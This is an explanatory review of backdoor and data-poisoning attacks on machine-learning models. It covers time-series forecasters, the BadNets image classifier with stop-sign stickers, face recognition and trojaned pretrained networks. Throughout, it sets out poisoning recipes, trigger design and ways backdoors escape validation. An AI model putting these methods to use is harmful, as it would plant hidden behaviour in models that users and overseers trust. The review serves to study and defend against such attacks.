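| *f* | *e* | *d* |
| *e* | *d* | *c* |
| *d* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | *b* | *a* |

This is called the Hankel transformation, after the type of matrix it produces. If Alice changes *c*, she alters three of the four rows, because *c* is the target in one and a feature in two others. Earlier attacks on linear regression did not cover this case, because they changed only the targets or only the features. Alice also cannot choose the table's twelve entries independently, because she controls only six numbers.

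The solution of Alfeld and colleagues was to split the calculation in two. If $D$ is Bob's table and Alice's loss is half the squared distance between his weights and her target weights, the chain rule gives:

$$
\nabla_\delta\, \ell_A = (\theta - \theta_{\text{target}})^\top \; \underbrace{\nabla_D\, \theta}_{\text{learner}} \;\; \underbrace{\nabla_\delta\, D}_{\text{transformation}}
$$

The learner term describes how Bob's weights respond to each entry in the table, and it comes from the formula for $d\theta/dv$ above. For ordinary least squares, with targets $y$ and features $X$, the response to a small change is:

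$$
d\theta = (X^\top X)^{-1}\left[\, X^\top dy + dX^\top (y - X\theta) - X^\top dX\, \theta \,\right]
$$

The transformation term contains only zeros and ones, which record where each value of the series appears in the table. If Bob prepares his data differently, Alice replaces this term and keeps the other. If he prepares it in several stages, she multiplies in one term for each stage.

Suppose, for example, that profits over three quarters were 4, 2 and 1, and Bob fits a model of order 1 without a constant. His table has two rows, in which 2 follows 4 and 1 follows 2. The best-fitting weight is 0.5, so he expects profits to keep halving. The middle value is the target in the first row, where raising it increases the weight by 0.2 per unit, and the feature in the second, where raising it lowers the weight by 0.05 per unit. These effects add up to an increase of 0.15 per unit. The first and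 last values appear only once each, and raising them changes the weight by −0.1 and 0.1 per unit respectively.

Alice would like Bob to learn a weight of 0.8, which implies a much slower decline. She searches for the best changes by projected gradient descent, the method that later researchers used against neural forecasters. Starting from small random changes, she repeats two steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
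\delta &\leftarrow \text{Proj}_C\big(\delta - \eta\, (\nabla_\delta\, \ell_A)^\top\big) \\
\theta &\leftarrow \arg\min_\theta \; \ell_B(v + \delta;\, \theta)
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first step, $\eta$ is the step size and Proj replaces any result outside her limits with the nearest permitted one. In the second step, she refits Bob's model to the altered series. Suppose the squares of her changes can add up to at most 0.25. If she starts from the true profits and takes a step large enough to reach this limit, she lowers the first quarter's profit by about 0.24, raises the second's by about 0.36 and raises the third's by about 0.24. Bob's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.60, and further rounds raise it only to about 0.602.

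### The 2019 experiment and its arithmetic

Alfeld and colleagues tested the attack on 100 artificial series of 100 daily values. They generated each series from a different random model of order 7, with noise of standard deviation 1, and kept only stationary models, whose series settle into a stable pattern. For each series they drew 150 sets of target weights, 50 at each of three distances from the weights Bob would have learned from clean data. They limited the size of Alice's changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, to 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2. If Alice spread her changes evenly over the 100 values, a limit of 0.25 would let her change each value by 0.025.

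The table gives Alice's average loss after the attack. The first row follows from the paper's definition of the loss as half the squared distance and was not measured.

| Limit on Alice's changes | Target at distance 1.294 | Target at distance 1.399 | Target at distance 1.514 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (calculated) | 0.837 | 0.979 | 1.146 |
| 0.25 | 0.393 | 0.573 | 0.722 |
| 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.545 | 0.693 |
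| 1 | 0.333 | 0.502 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.446 | 0.580 |

The paper's commentary on these figures contains several mistakes. It states that the weakest attacker moved Bob's model an average of 0.911 towards the nearest targets, having subtracted the loss of 0.393 from the distance of 1.294. The difference is 0.901, and the loss should not be subtracted from the distance anyway, because it is half a squared distance. A loss of 0.393 corresponds to a distance of about 0.89, so Alice would have reduced the distance of 1.29 by roughly 0.4. The paper also reports 45,000 attacks, which is correct for three limits, but the table has four, so there should have been 60,000.

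Alfeld and colleagues were surprised that Alice's loss rose much faster than the distance to her target, and left the explanation to future work. Most of the faster rise occurs because the loss squares the distance. From the nearest target to the farthest, the loss rose by 0.329 under the tightest limit, and it would have risen by 0.309 with no attack.

The comparisons between limits don't depend on any of this. Alice did better with a larger limit at every distance, but raising it from 0.25 to 2 reduced her loss by only 20–25%, and on average she remained well short of her target. The first 0.25 seems to have achieved far more than the next 1.75, which is odd enough that someone should repeat the experiment before relying on it. The experiment also measured only how far the weights moved, and models with rather different weights can make similar forecasts, so the results don't show how much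 Bob would overpay for the company.

*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) uses noise generated by an autoregressive process to poison the training images of classifiers, so it does not cover attacks on forecasters.

### Backdoors in neural forecasters

The 2019 method works only when the learner has a single best fit that satisfies a known equation. Neural networks generally don't have one, so later researchers approximated the two-level problem. Many also changed the goal from shifting all of Bob's forecasts to planting a backdoor that leaves the forecasts accurate until a trigger appears in the recent values.

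*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its backdoor attack as the first on forecasts of several related series, such as readings from hundreds of traffic sensors. The attacker picks moments in the training history and replaces the four values before each one with a trigger, made by adding small deviations to the last genuine value. The attacker then replaces the next seven values with the pattern the model is meant to forecast. A model trained on this history learns to forecast that pattern after the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to change any labels separately, because the later values in a time series are the labels.

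Lin and colleagues trained a network that generates triggers together with a stand-in for the victim's model. They updated the two in turn, so that the triggers improved against a model that was itself learning from the poisoned data. The generator calculates each trigger from the six values before it, so an attacker can use the backdoor on a live sensor, where later readings are not yet available. The moments that a clean model forecast badly were the easiest to poison.

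In the main tests, they poisoned 3% of the moments in 30% of the series. Each poisoned moment involves eleven altered values, so up to a tenth of all the values in the dataset could be false.

In results averaged over three types of model on data from 358 Californian traffic sensors, clean models' forecasts differed from the attacker's pattern by 35.6, and poisoned models' forecasts differed from it by 17.5 when the trigger was present. On ordinary traffic, clean models had an error of 17.3 and poisoned models had an error of 18.2, so the poisoned models followed the attacker's pattern about as closely as they forecast real traffic. Two anomaly-detection programs did little better than chance at finding the altered segments.

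Optimising the trigger was not always necessary. On the same data, a random trigger had no effect on one type of model but worked almost as well as the optimised trigger on another (15.7 against 14.1). On a second traffic dataset, the random trigger clearly beat the optimised one against the second model type, which contradicts the claim in the paper's appendix that the optimised attack won in every case on that dataset.

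In this attack, the false pattern has to begin immediately after the trigger and at the same time in every series. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by building the intended delay for each series into the trigger. For example, an attacker manipulates traffic readings at about six in the evening, and the model then forecasts congestion on the detours at about half past six, on the main road at about seven, and around metro stations later in the evening. The attacker needs access to the training data but doesn't need to know which model the victim will train.

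Both attacks covered forecasts of only 12 steps. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the range to 720 steps, although the false pattern fills only the first 396. The attack was tested on 96-step forecasts with seven datasets and six types of model. On standardised data, the poisoned models' forecasts missed the attacker's pattern by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.67 for the 2024 attack and about 0.72 for clean models. The average error on clean inputs rose by less than 1%. The attack poisoned 10% of the training examples by default, but it still worked at 1%.

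The comparison with the 2024 attack is somewhat unfair, because Xiang and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker. Theirs runs the training service, as in BadNets, and can change the training procedure as well as the data. For example, it gives extra weight to the few poisoned examples. When they used the standard procedure on one dataset, the error against the pattern rose from 0.31 to 0.56, which was still lower than the 2024 attack's 0.75.

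A victim with enough clean data could largely undo the attack. In tests on three datasets, fine-tuning with half of the original training data removed 86–95% of the backdoor's effect, while fine-tuning with 5% removed 18–52%. The victim could not tell from accuracy on clean inputs whether the backdoor was gone. Someone who pays a service to avoid the cost of training may also be reluctant to fine-tune on half of the data.

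### Pretrained forecasters

These attackers all poison a model trained for a particular task. With a pretrained forecaster such as Chronos, an attacker could instead corrupt the pretraining data. As *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes, Chronos learned from public datasets and artificial series. A later model, Timer-S1, learned from more than a trillion time points, including the collections used for Chronos and the model Moirai. A corrupted public series could therefore end up in several models, and their users would have no practical way to inspect it.

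Nobody seems to have published a test of such an attack on a forecaster. The closest example is BackTransfer, which planted backdoors, triggered by triangular waves, in pretrained models that classify time series. *Mind the Intention* (2026) studies backdoors in forecasts for electricity networks but explicitly excludes forecasters built on language models. The size and mixture of the training data may give pretrained forecasters some protection. Moirai's developers, for example, capped each dataset's contribution to stop large ones from dominating, which would also limit the influence of a poisoned one. An attacker would also find it hard to corrupt artificial series, since the developers generate those themselves. Without experiments, it is hard to tell how much these obstacles would help, especially against a backdoor, which needs to affect only the forecasts that follow its trigger.

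## How BadNets trained a backdoor into an image classifier

The backdoors in neural forecasters use a method that Gu and colleagues developed for image classifiers in 2017. In their attack, the attacker is an outside trainer the user has hired.

### What the user specifies and what she checks

The user chooses the architecture: the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the function that each neuron applies to its inputs. She sends this description, $F$, to the trainer with a training set, and the trainer returns the weights $\Theta'$. She also keeps a validation set that the trainer never sees, and she accepts the network only if its accuracy on that set reaches a target $a^*$:

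$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{\text{valid}}) \ge a^*$$

The target may come from her knowledge of the field, a contract with the trainer, or the accuracy of a simpler model she trained herself. She doesn't see any of the training, so the trainer can do as he likes with the data, settings and weights.

A dishonest trainer returns weights $\Theta^{adv}$ in place of the honest weights $\Theta^*$. They have to pass the user's test, which is his first condition. His second concerns inputs with the trigger. Let $P(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let $l(x)$ be the label he wants for it. Then he needs:

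$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } P(x) = 1: \qquad \arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \ne \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

The network gives each class a probability, and arg max picks the class with the highest one. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses $l(x)$, for example "speed limit" for a stop sign with a sticker. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do. Read strictly, the condition requires success on every triggered input, which no experiment could confirm. Gu and colleagues instead measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the network did what the attacker intended.

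The user's test cannot reveal the backdoor if none of her validation images contains the trigger, and that is very likely if the trainer has chosen a rare one. Suppose one ordinary image in 100,000 contains it. A user with 10,000 validation images then has about a 90% chance of having no triggered image. A single triggered image would lower the measured accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point.

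*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The trainer makes the classifier respond to a pattern in the last digits of the requested amount, then charges applicants to tell them exactly how much to ask for. The bank can easily verify that the classifier handles typical applications well, but random spot-checks are unlikely to include an application with the right last digits.

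### The poisoning recipe

A trainer may write the weights by hand, but it is hard to work out suitable values for a whole network. Gu and colleagues let the ordinary training algorithm find them:

1. Pick a fraction $p$ of the training images at random.
2. Copy these images and add the trigger to each copy.
3. Give each copy the label that the attacker wants.
4. Put the copies into the training set with the originals, and train.

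If $D$ is the user's training set, $S$ the images picked from it, and $\tau(x)$ the image $x$ with the trigger added, the trainer is solving:

$$
\Theta^{adv} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \; \sum_{(x,z) \in D} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x), z\big) \; + \; \sum_{x \in S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(\tau(x)), l(x)\big)
$$

The first sum is the loss on the user's own data, where $z$ is the correct label, and the second is the loss on the triggered copies. Because the originals stay in the training set, the network trains on both a 7 labeled 7 and the same 7 with one bright pixel in the corner, labeled 8. The two images differ only in that pixel, so the network can match both labels only by using it. The originals also keep the network from labeling ordinary 7s as 8s, because that would raise the first sum.

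In some of the digit attacks, the training error did not converge until Gu and colleagues changed the step size or batch size. Their threat model allows this, but an attacker who can only contribute data could not change these settings.

### Why an unchanged network has room for both tasks

The attacker must fit the backdoor into a single network with the architecture the user specified, because she would notice any extra parts. That network has to classify images correctly, produce the false labels, and detect the trigger to decide which answer to give. An attacker who was free to choose the architecture could use a separate network for each task.

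A much simpler classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose it has a single layer that computes a weighted sum of an image's pixels for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the highest sum. In the handwritten digit images that Gu and colleagues used, the bottom right corner is always dark, so the pixels there are zero and their weights have no effect on ordinary images. If the attacker gives one of those pixels a very large weight in the sum for 5, the classifier labels every image in which that pixel is bright as a 5. Its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary images it classifies correctly, does not change.

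This trick cannot turn every digit into the next one, with 9 becoming 0. Lighting the pixel adds the same amount $c_i$ to the total for digit $i$ in every image. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires $c_1 > c_0$, turning a 1 into a 2 requires $c_2 > c_1$, and so on up to $c_9 > c_8$. Together these imply $c_9 > c_0$, but turning a 9 into a 0 requires $c_0 > c_9$.

A hidden layer removes the difficulty. Suppose that $e_7$ is 1 when earlier neurons have found a 7 and 0 otherwise, and that $t$ is 1 when the trigger is present. A standard type of neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero if it isn't, so it can compute

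$$\max(0,\; e_7 + t - 1)$$

which is 1 only for a 7 with the trigger. A large weight from this neuron to the digit 8 produces the false label. Ten such neurons would cover all ten digits, and the digit network had 512 neurons in its hidden fully connected layer. Training is unlikely to arrive at anything so tidy, but the architecture clearly has space for it.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) turned this intuition into a theorem for problems with two classes. Its memorization capacity is, roughly, the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs whose labels a learner could set at will while still classifying practically all real data correctly. A backdoor attack can succeed by the paper's criteria exactly when this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each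 with its own trigger.

For a linear classifier with $d$ inputs whose real data vary in only $s$ directions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. The dark corner of the digit images is a direction in which the real data don't vary. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a randomly chosen direction will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the real data look like.

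Manoj and Blum also give a case in which no backdoor is possible. The classifier is a straight boundary through a fixed point, and real data fill the region on both sides. Any movement of the boundary misclassifies some real data, so an attacker cannot change the classifier without reducing its accuracy. Image networks can probably change in many ways without losing accuracy, but the paper's worked examples are far simpler than a neural network, and the theorem assumes a learner that fits its training data perfectly. Whether a particular network can hold a backdoor without losing accuracy still has to be tested.

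### Handwritten digits

The first tests used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. The network was convolutional, meaning its first layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter responds to a particular local pattern. When trained on clean data, the network classified 99.5% of test images correctly. Gu and colleagues tried two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner of the image.

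In the single-target attack, the trigger makes the network label one digit as another chosen by the attacker. The researchers trained a network with the single-pixel trigger for each of the 90 possible pairs. On clean images, these networks had error rates of 0.45% to 0.67%, against 0.5% for the network trained without a backdoor, so a user who required 99.3% accuracy would have accepted them all. On triggered images, the networks failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time, with the highest rate in the network trained to label a 1 as a 5.

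In the all-to-all attack, the harder one from the previous example, the trigger raises every digit by one, so the network still has to recognize the digit correctly before it can give the false answer. It failed to do so on 0.56% of triggered images, slightly above the 0.50% error rate of a baseline network, trained without the backdoor, on clean images. The digit 9 caused the most errors in both cases, so many of the failures may have been misread handwriting. On clean images, the backdoored network's error rate was 0.48%, slightly lower than the baseline's.

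Gu and colleagues then looked at the filters in the first layer. In the networks trained with the single-pixel and pattern triggers, some filters seemed to recognise only the trigger. Training had evidently produced a trigger detector inside the standard architecture without anyone designing one.

The BadNets experiments also varied the share of triggered images in the training set. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable but raised the error rate on clean images. The paper reports that the attack still worked with a share of 10%, which was the lowest of the three shares plotted in the 2019 journal version (10%, 33% and 50%), and later attackers needed far less.

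MNIST was a convenient starting point, and it gave the attacker three advantages that a street scene does not. The images are small and centred, a network trained on clean data classifies almost all of them correctly, and the trigger always appears at the same spot on a black background.

### Stickers on American traffic signs

For a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images, taken from cars, of U.S. traffic signs. Their network, Faster R-CNN, is an object detector, so it finds the signs in a scene as well as classifying them. One part extracts features from the image, another proposes regions that may contain an object, and a third classifies each region as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign, a warning sign or no sign.

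The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed on the lower part of the sign. The researchers used software to paste them into the training images. The dataset records each sign's position and size in the image, so they could scale the trigger to match, but it doesn't record the sign's angle, so they could not tilt the trigger to match.

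In the single-target attack, the sticker is meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The table gives the results, in per cent, for one network per sticker.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs read correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs read correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs read correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
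| All clean signs read correctly | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The backdoor worked more than nine times out of ten with each sticker. A sticker can also cause errors in a network without a backdoor by covering part of the sign, but this explains little of the result. In a separate test, the network without a backdoor correctly classified 81.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them, so it misclassified at most 18.7% as speed limits.

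The loss of clean accuracy was larger than the introduction to BadNets suggests. The introduction puts it at less than 1%, with a yellow Post-it note as the example. That is correct for the yellow square, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and the flower backdoor raised it by 0.2, but the bomb lowered it by 2.9. On speed-limit signs, all three backdoored networks were less accurate than the honestly trained one, by 5.4 points for the yellow square, 12 for the bomb and 3.6 for the flower. Better results on warning signs offset some of this loss in the overall figures, which seem to give more weight to warning signs. If all three types of sign counted equally, accuracy would have fallen by 1.7 points with the yellow square and 4.3 with the bomb.

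Gu and colleagues call the clean accuracy of all three backdoored networks comparable to the honest network's and conclude that they would pass validation. That depends on the accuracy the user requires. A user who required 85% would accept all three, while one who required 90% would accept only the network with the flower trigger. A user who checked each type of sign separately might well question the 76.3% accuracy on speed limits, but she would have no honest network to compare it with and could easily attribute the figure to a difficult dataset. Gu and colleagues also did not report how much accuracy varies between honest networks trained repeatedly on the same data, so it is hard to say how much of each difference the backdoor caused.

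BadNets also describes a random-target attack, in which the sticker should make the network give any wrong answer. With the yellow square, the backdoored network's accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%. The sticker also lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor, from 90.0% to 82.0%. Guessing among the three types of sign would be right about a third of the time, so the backdoored network must have recognised most of the signs and then given a different answer. Its accuracy on signs without stickers was 86.4%, a loss of 3.6 points that the paper describes as marginal.

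The trigger detector was harder to find in these networks than in the digit networks. No filters in the early layers responded to the sticker alone, perhaps because the signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles. But Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present. They later amplified these neurons to help the backdoor survive when a user retrained the network on Swedish signs.

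To test the backdoor physically, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The stickers in the training images had all been added digitally, so this is some evidence that the backdoor also works with real ones. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from one photograph, and a car would see the sign from many distances and angles as it approached.

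### Honest networks misread stickers too

An attacker may be able to make a network misread a stop sign even if the network was trained honestly. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, carefully calculated changes to an image can make such a network misclassify it. These altered images are called adversarial examples, and using them is a deployment-time attack. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) produced them by putting stickers on real signs.

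The two attacks solve opposite problems. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $\delta$ the sticker, $y^*$ the label that the attacker wants and $J$ the loss. Leaving out some details, they are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{adversarial sticker:} \quad & \min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, J\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y^*\big) \\
\text{backdoor:} \quad & \min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, J\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y^*\big) + \text{loss on clean images}
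\end{aligned}
$$

The difference is the same as that between padding spam with words to get it past a filter and planting a backdoor in the filter, except that here the attacker uses a sticker instead of words.

Eykholt and colleagues optimised their sticker over many photographs of the sign, adding simulated changes in brightness and position so that it would work under varied conditions. They restricted it to areas where it would look like graffiti and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The resulting sticker was a set of black and white rectangles. Their classifier, which was 91% accurate on 17 types of American sign, classified the altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 combinations of distance and angle that they tried. In video from a moving car, it made the same error in 84.8% of sampled frames.

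This is a much more convincing physical demonstration than a single photograph of a Post-it note. It also raises the question of what a backdoor adds. Gu and colleagues, who had seen an early version of the work, gave two answers.

First, a backdoor lets the attacker choose the sticker, which could make it less noticeable. Eykholt and colleagues needed the classifier's weights to calculate an adversarial sticker. They also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it, and the success rate fell to about 70% with a looser, partly random crop. A detector such as Faster R-CNN does its own cropping. The BadNets backdoor worked on one such detector, but *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that stickers like Eykholt's did not work on the detectors of the time.

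Part of this advantage soon disappeared. Eykholt and colleagues extended their method to a detector called YOLO. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the attacker puts a sticker with faint dots on the camera instead of the sign, so there is nothing on the road to notice. A backdoor's owner can still pick an everyday object as the trigger and know in advance that it will work.

The second answer is that adversarial examples exploit accidental flaws in models that nobody has tampered with. Somebody may eventually fix those flaws, but backdoors would remain. Neural networks are designed to recognise features of an image and respond to them, so there is no obvious reason why a method that removes accidental weaknesses would also remove a rule that the network learned from its training data.

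In 2017 this was only a prediction, but Goldwasser and colleagues later proved a version of it. Even if a perfect training method produced networks with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could deliver a network in which every input has one, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient test that only queries the network could tell the difference. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A circuit in the network checks whether part of each input is a valid signature of the rest and, if it is, outputs the attacker's answer. Nobody without the key can find an input on which the backdoored network and the original disagree, or make a new trigger from old ones. A Post-it note trigger lacks this protection because anyone who sees it work can copy it.

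By the standards of BadNets, the signature construction is flawed because its checking circuit runs alongside the original network. Gu and colleagues ruled out a similar design, a separate trigger detector, because the user would see it. The proof therefore applies best to a user who can only send inputs and read the answers.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reported that networks nobody has tampered with can contain "natural backdoors", small patterns that work much like planted triggers. The paper also tested five networks that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand adversarial examples. After training against only small image changes, a search still found patterns that worked more than 70% of the time. Training against larger changes reduced that search's success to 20%, but a different search found a pattern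 with 60% success in a network trained against even larger changes. Adversarial training also made the networks noticeably less accurate.

An attacker who can examine a network trained without a backdoor may find a trigger that already works on it. This makes the case for planting one weaker than Gu and colleagues suggested, although an attacker who relies on an existing trigger cannot choose what it looks like.

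### Is a malicious trainer too strong an assumption?

The threat model is open to doubt, even if the results hold. An attacker who controls all of training can do more than one who supplies a share of the data, and a company that sells training has a reputation to lose. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker is more powerful than earlier ones. They argue that the damage is also more serious, because the user won't see it in validation, and that the high cost of deep learning has made outsourcing common.

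Their evidence for this last point is that two days before the submission deadline of a major conference in 2017, the price of a large Amazon server with 16 graphics processors reached its maximum of $144 an hour. This shows that researchers were renting machines. But someone who rents a server normally runs their own training code on it, and a dishonest provider would have to interfere with that code while it ran. Sending away a dataset and getting back a set of weights is a different arrangement, and the server price is weak evidence of how many people used it.

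There are better reasons to take the threat seriously. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, at least for some simple networks, a trainer needs to control only the random numbers. One of their examples is a network with a single hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest trainer draws the weights $g_i$ at random and fits only the $w_i$ to the data. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that its product with $k$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since $\cos(2\pi(u + \tfrac{1}{2})) = -\cos(2\pi u)$, every term changes sign and the network's classification flips. Even with the complete network and the training data, the user could not tell these weights from honest ones without solving a lattice problem that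 cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

This trainer uses exactly the data and the algorithm that the user asked for, and he could give her a mathematical proof of this if she demanded one. To be safe, she would have to provide the random numbers herself or have him prove that he drew them properly. Such proofs take the trainer considerably more work than the training itself, and they don't help a user who hires him for his expertise and cannot say what the correct procedure would be. The backdoor is a proof of concept, though. Developers normally train a network further, adjusting all its weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this type of backdoor would survive that.

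The BadNets experiments used only a small part of the power that their threat model gives the attacker. Gu and colleagues created backdoors by adding mislabelled images to the training set and, in some of the digit attacks, adjusting a few settings. They never wrote weights by hand. In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the attacker only adds data, and the number of examples he needs does not grow with the size of the clean training set. His examples could therefore be a tiny share of a large enough dataset, and someone who contributes a few images to a public collection might achieve what BadNets assigned to the trainer.

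## Backdoors planted with less access

The attacker in BadNets runs the whole training process. Other researchers soon showed that he can manage with far less than that.

### Adding a few photos to someone else's data

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered a face recognition system that controls which rooms a company's staff can enter. The attacker works on the team that collects the training photos, or has broken into its computers. He can add a few labelled photos, but he doesn't know the network's architecture and can't see the rest of the data. He wants the system to mistake him for a colleague with access to more rooms.

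Chen and colleagues tested this on DeepID, a nine-layer network that they trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Without poisoning, it identified 97.8% of test images correctly. They counted an identification only if the network's confidence was above 85%.

In the simplest attack, the attacker takes one photo of himself, makes five copies with faint random noise, and labels them with the colleague's name. In each of ten trials, the network then identified the original photo and 20 fresh noisy copies as the colleague. The noise changed each pixel by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the test images were almost identical to the poisoned ones, and the result doesn't show that the network would misidentify a new photo of the attacker.

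For a trigger that works on anyone's face, the attacker can blend a pattern $k$ into photos $x$ of many people:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ sets how strongly the pattern shows. The attacker can keep it low in the training photos, which someone may inspect, and raise it when using the backdoor. Chen and colleagues added 115 training photos containing random noise at a ratio of 0.2, which was hard to see. The network gave the attacker's label to 97.4% of test photos with the noise at 0.5, but to only 1.8% of those with the noise at 0.1. A Hello Kitty cartoon was plainly visible at 0.2, but including it in the training photos at only 0.02 was enough for the attack to succeed on 83% of test photos with the cartoon at 0.2.

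An attacker can't blend a cartoon into his face in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also used glasses as triggers. Pasting purple sunglasses onto 57 training photos gave a success rate of about 90%. The sunglasses worked equally well when they were 80% transparent in the training photos and solid in the test photos. Under the same conditions, a large pair of black-framed glasses succeeded only 7% of the time, perhaps because thin frames cover less of the face. With 577 photos, every pair had a success rate above 90%.

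Finally, five friends of the researchers posed in real sunglasses and reading glasses, from five angles each. To test each friend, the researchers poisoned the training set with photos of the other four and some digitally edited photos. With the sunglasses, two of the five friends passed as the target from every angle after 40 poisoned photos, but the other three did not even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well, although after 80 poisoned photos every friend passed from at least one angle. These rates are rough because there were only five test photos per person for each pair of glasses, but they are better evidence than the single photograph of a stop sign in BadNets.

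Fifty-seven poisoned photos were only about 0.01% of the training set, but they all carried the same person's name. The average person had about 470 genuine photos, so 57 poisoned ones would have made up about 11% of an average target's photos, and 115 about 20%. The network also trained on 90 photos of each person in each of its 450 passes through the data. Even with only five poisoned photos, it would have trained on one about once per pass.

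Chen and colleagues also tried VGG-Face, a network whose first 37 layers had been trained on clean photos, so only the last layer learned from the poisoned data. This made some triggers harder to plant and others easier. The Hello Kitty pattern needed 1,154 photos to reach 93%, while random noise reached 99.9% with 11.

### Altering a finished model without its data

People who publish a trained model often don't release its training data. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) planted backdoors in such models. Their main example was again VGG-Face, which they altered to identify anyone with the trigger as the actor A. J. Buckley.

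They first tried the obvious method of training the network a little further on photos of strangers with the trigger added. The network then labeled 99% of triggered photos of strangers as Buckley, but only 36% of triggered photos of people it was originally trained to recognize. This type of training changes the weights only slightly, to preserve what the network has learned, and the changes were too small to override its existing answers.

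The attack that worked has five steps:

1. Choose a shape and position for the trigger, such as a square or a logo in one corner.
2. Choose a neuron in a middle layer that the input can easily influence. Liu and colleagues took the one whose incoming weights had the largest total size, ignoring their signs.
3. Adjust the pixels inside the shape until this neuron becomes very active.
4. For each person the network knows, construct a substitute training image. Start from the average of many public photos of faces, and adjust the pixels until the network confidently identifies the result as that person.
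5. Retrain the layers after the chosen neuron on two versions of each substitute, a plain one with the person's own name and one with the trigger and Buckley's name.

The third step uses gradient descent, restricted to the trigger. If $n(x)$ is the neuron's activity on input $x$, $v$ is a high target value, $\eta$ is the step size and $M$ is 1 inside the shape and 0 elsewhere, the attacker repeats

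$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\, M \circ \nabla_x \big(v - n(x)\big)^2$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two arrays pixel by pixel. In one case this raised the neuron's activity from 0 to 107. Retraining then only has to connect that neuron to Buckley's name. An arbitrary logo would affect many neurons slightly, and strengthening all their connections would spoil the network's ordinary answers. The price is that the attacker chooses the shape of his trigger but not the pattern inside it, whereas in BadNets he could use any sticker.

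The substitute images keep the network from labeling every face as Buckley, as the user's own photos do in the BadNets recipe. Most of them look nothing like the people they represent, but smoothing out their pixel noise still raised accuracy on ordinary photos from 69.7% to 71.4%.

The choice of neuron made a large difference. In one comparison, a trigger designed to directly excite the output for Buckley worked on only 19% of photos of known people, while a trigger built around a middle neuron worked on 100%.

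In the main test on VGG-Face, the backdoor worked on 95.5% of triggered photos of people the network was trained to recognise and on all triggered photos of strangers. Accuracy on photos without the trigger fell by 2.6 points to 75.4%. The trigger also worked 89–100% of the time on networks for recognising speech, estimating age and classifying the attitude of a sentence. Liu and colleagues also made a simulated car turn off the road when it passed a certain billboard.

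Two of the paper's claims need correcting. Its summary of results describes the face trigger as 70% transparent, but its detailed tests show a success rate of only 36% at that transparency and 87% at 30%. The 70% figure is probably the trigger's opacity, which would make the trigger easier to see than the summary suggests. The abstract says an attack takes minutes to hours, but constructing the substitutes for VGG-Face took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, on a laptop. That is still much less than the weeks or months needed to train such a network.

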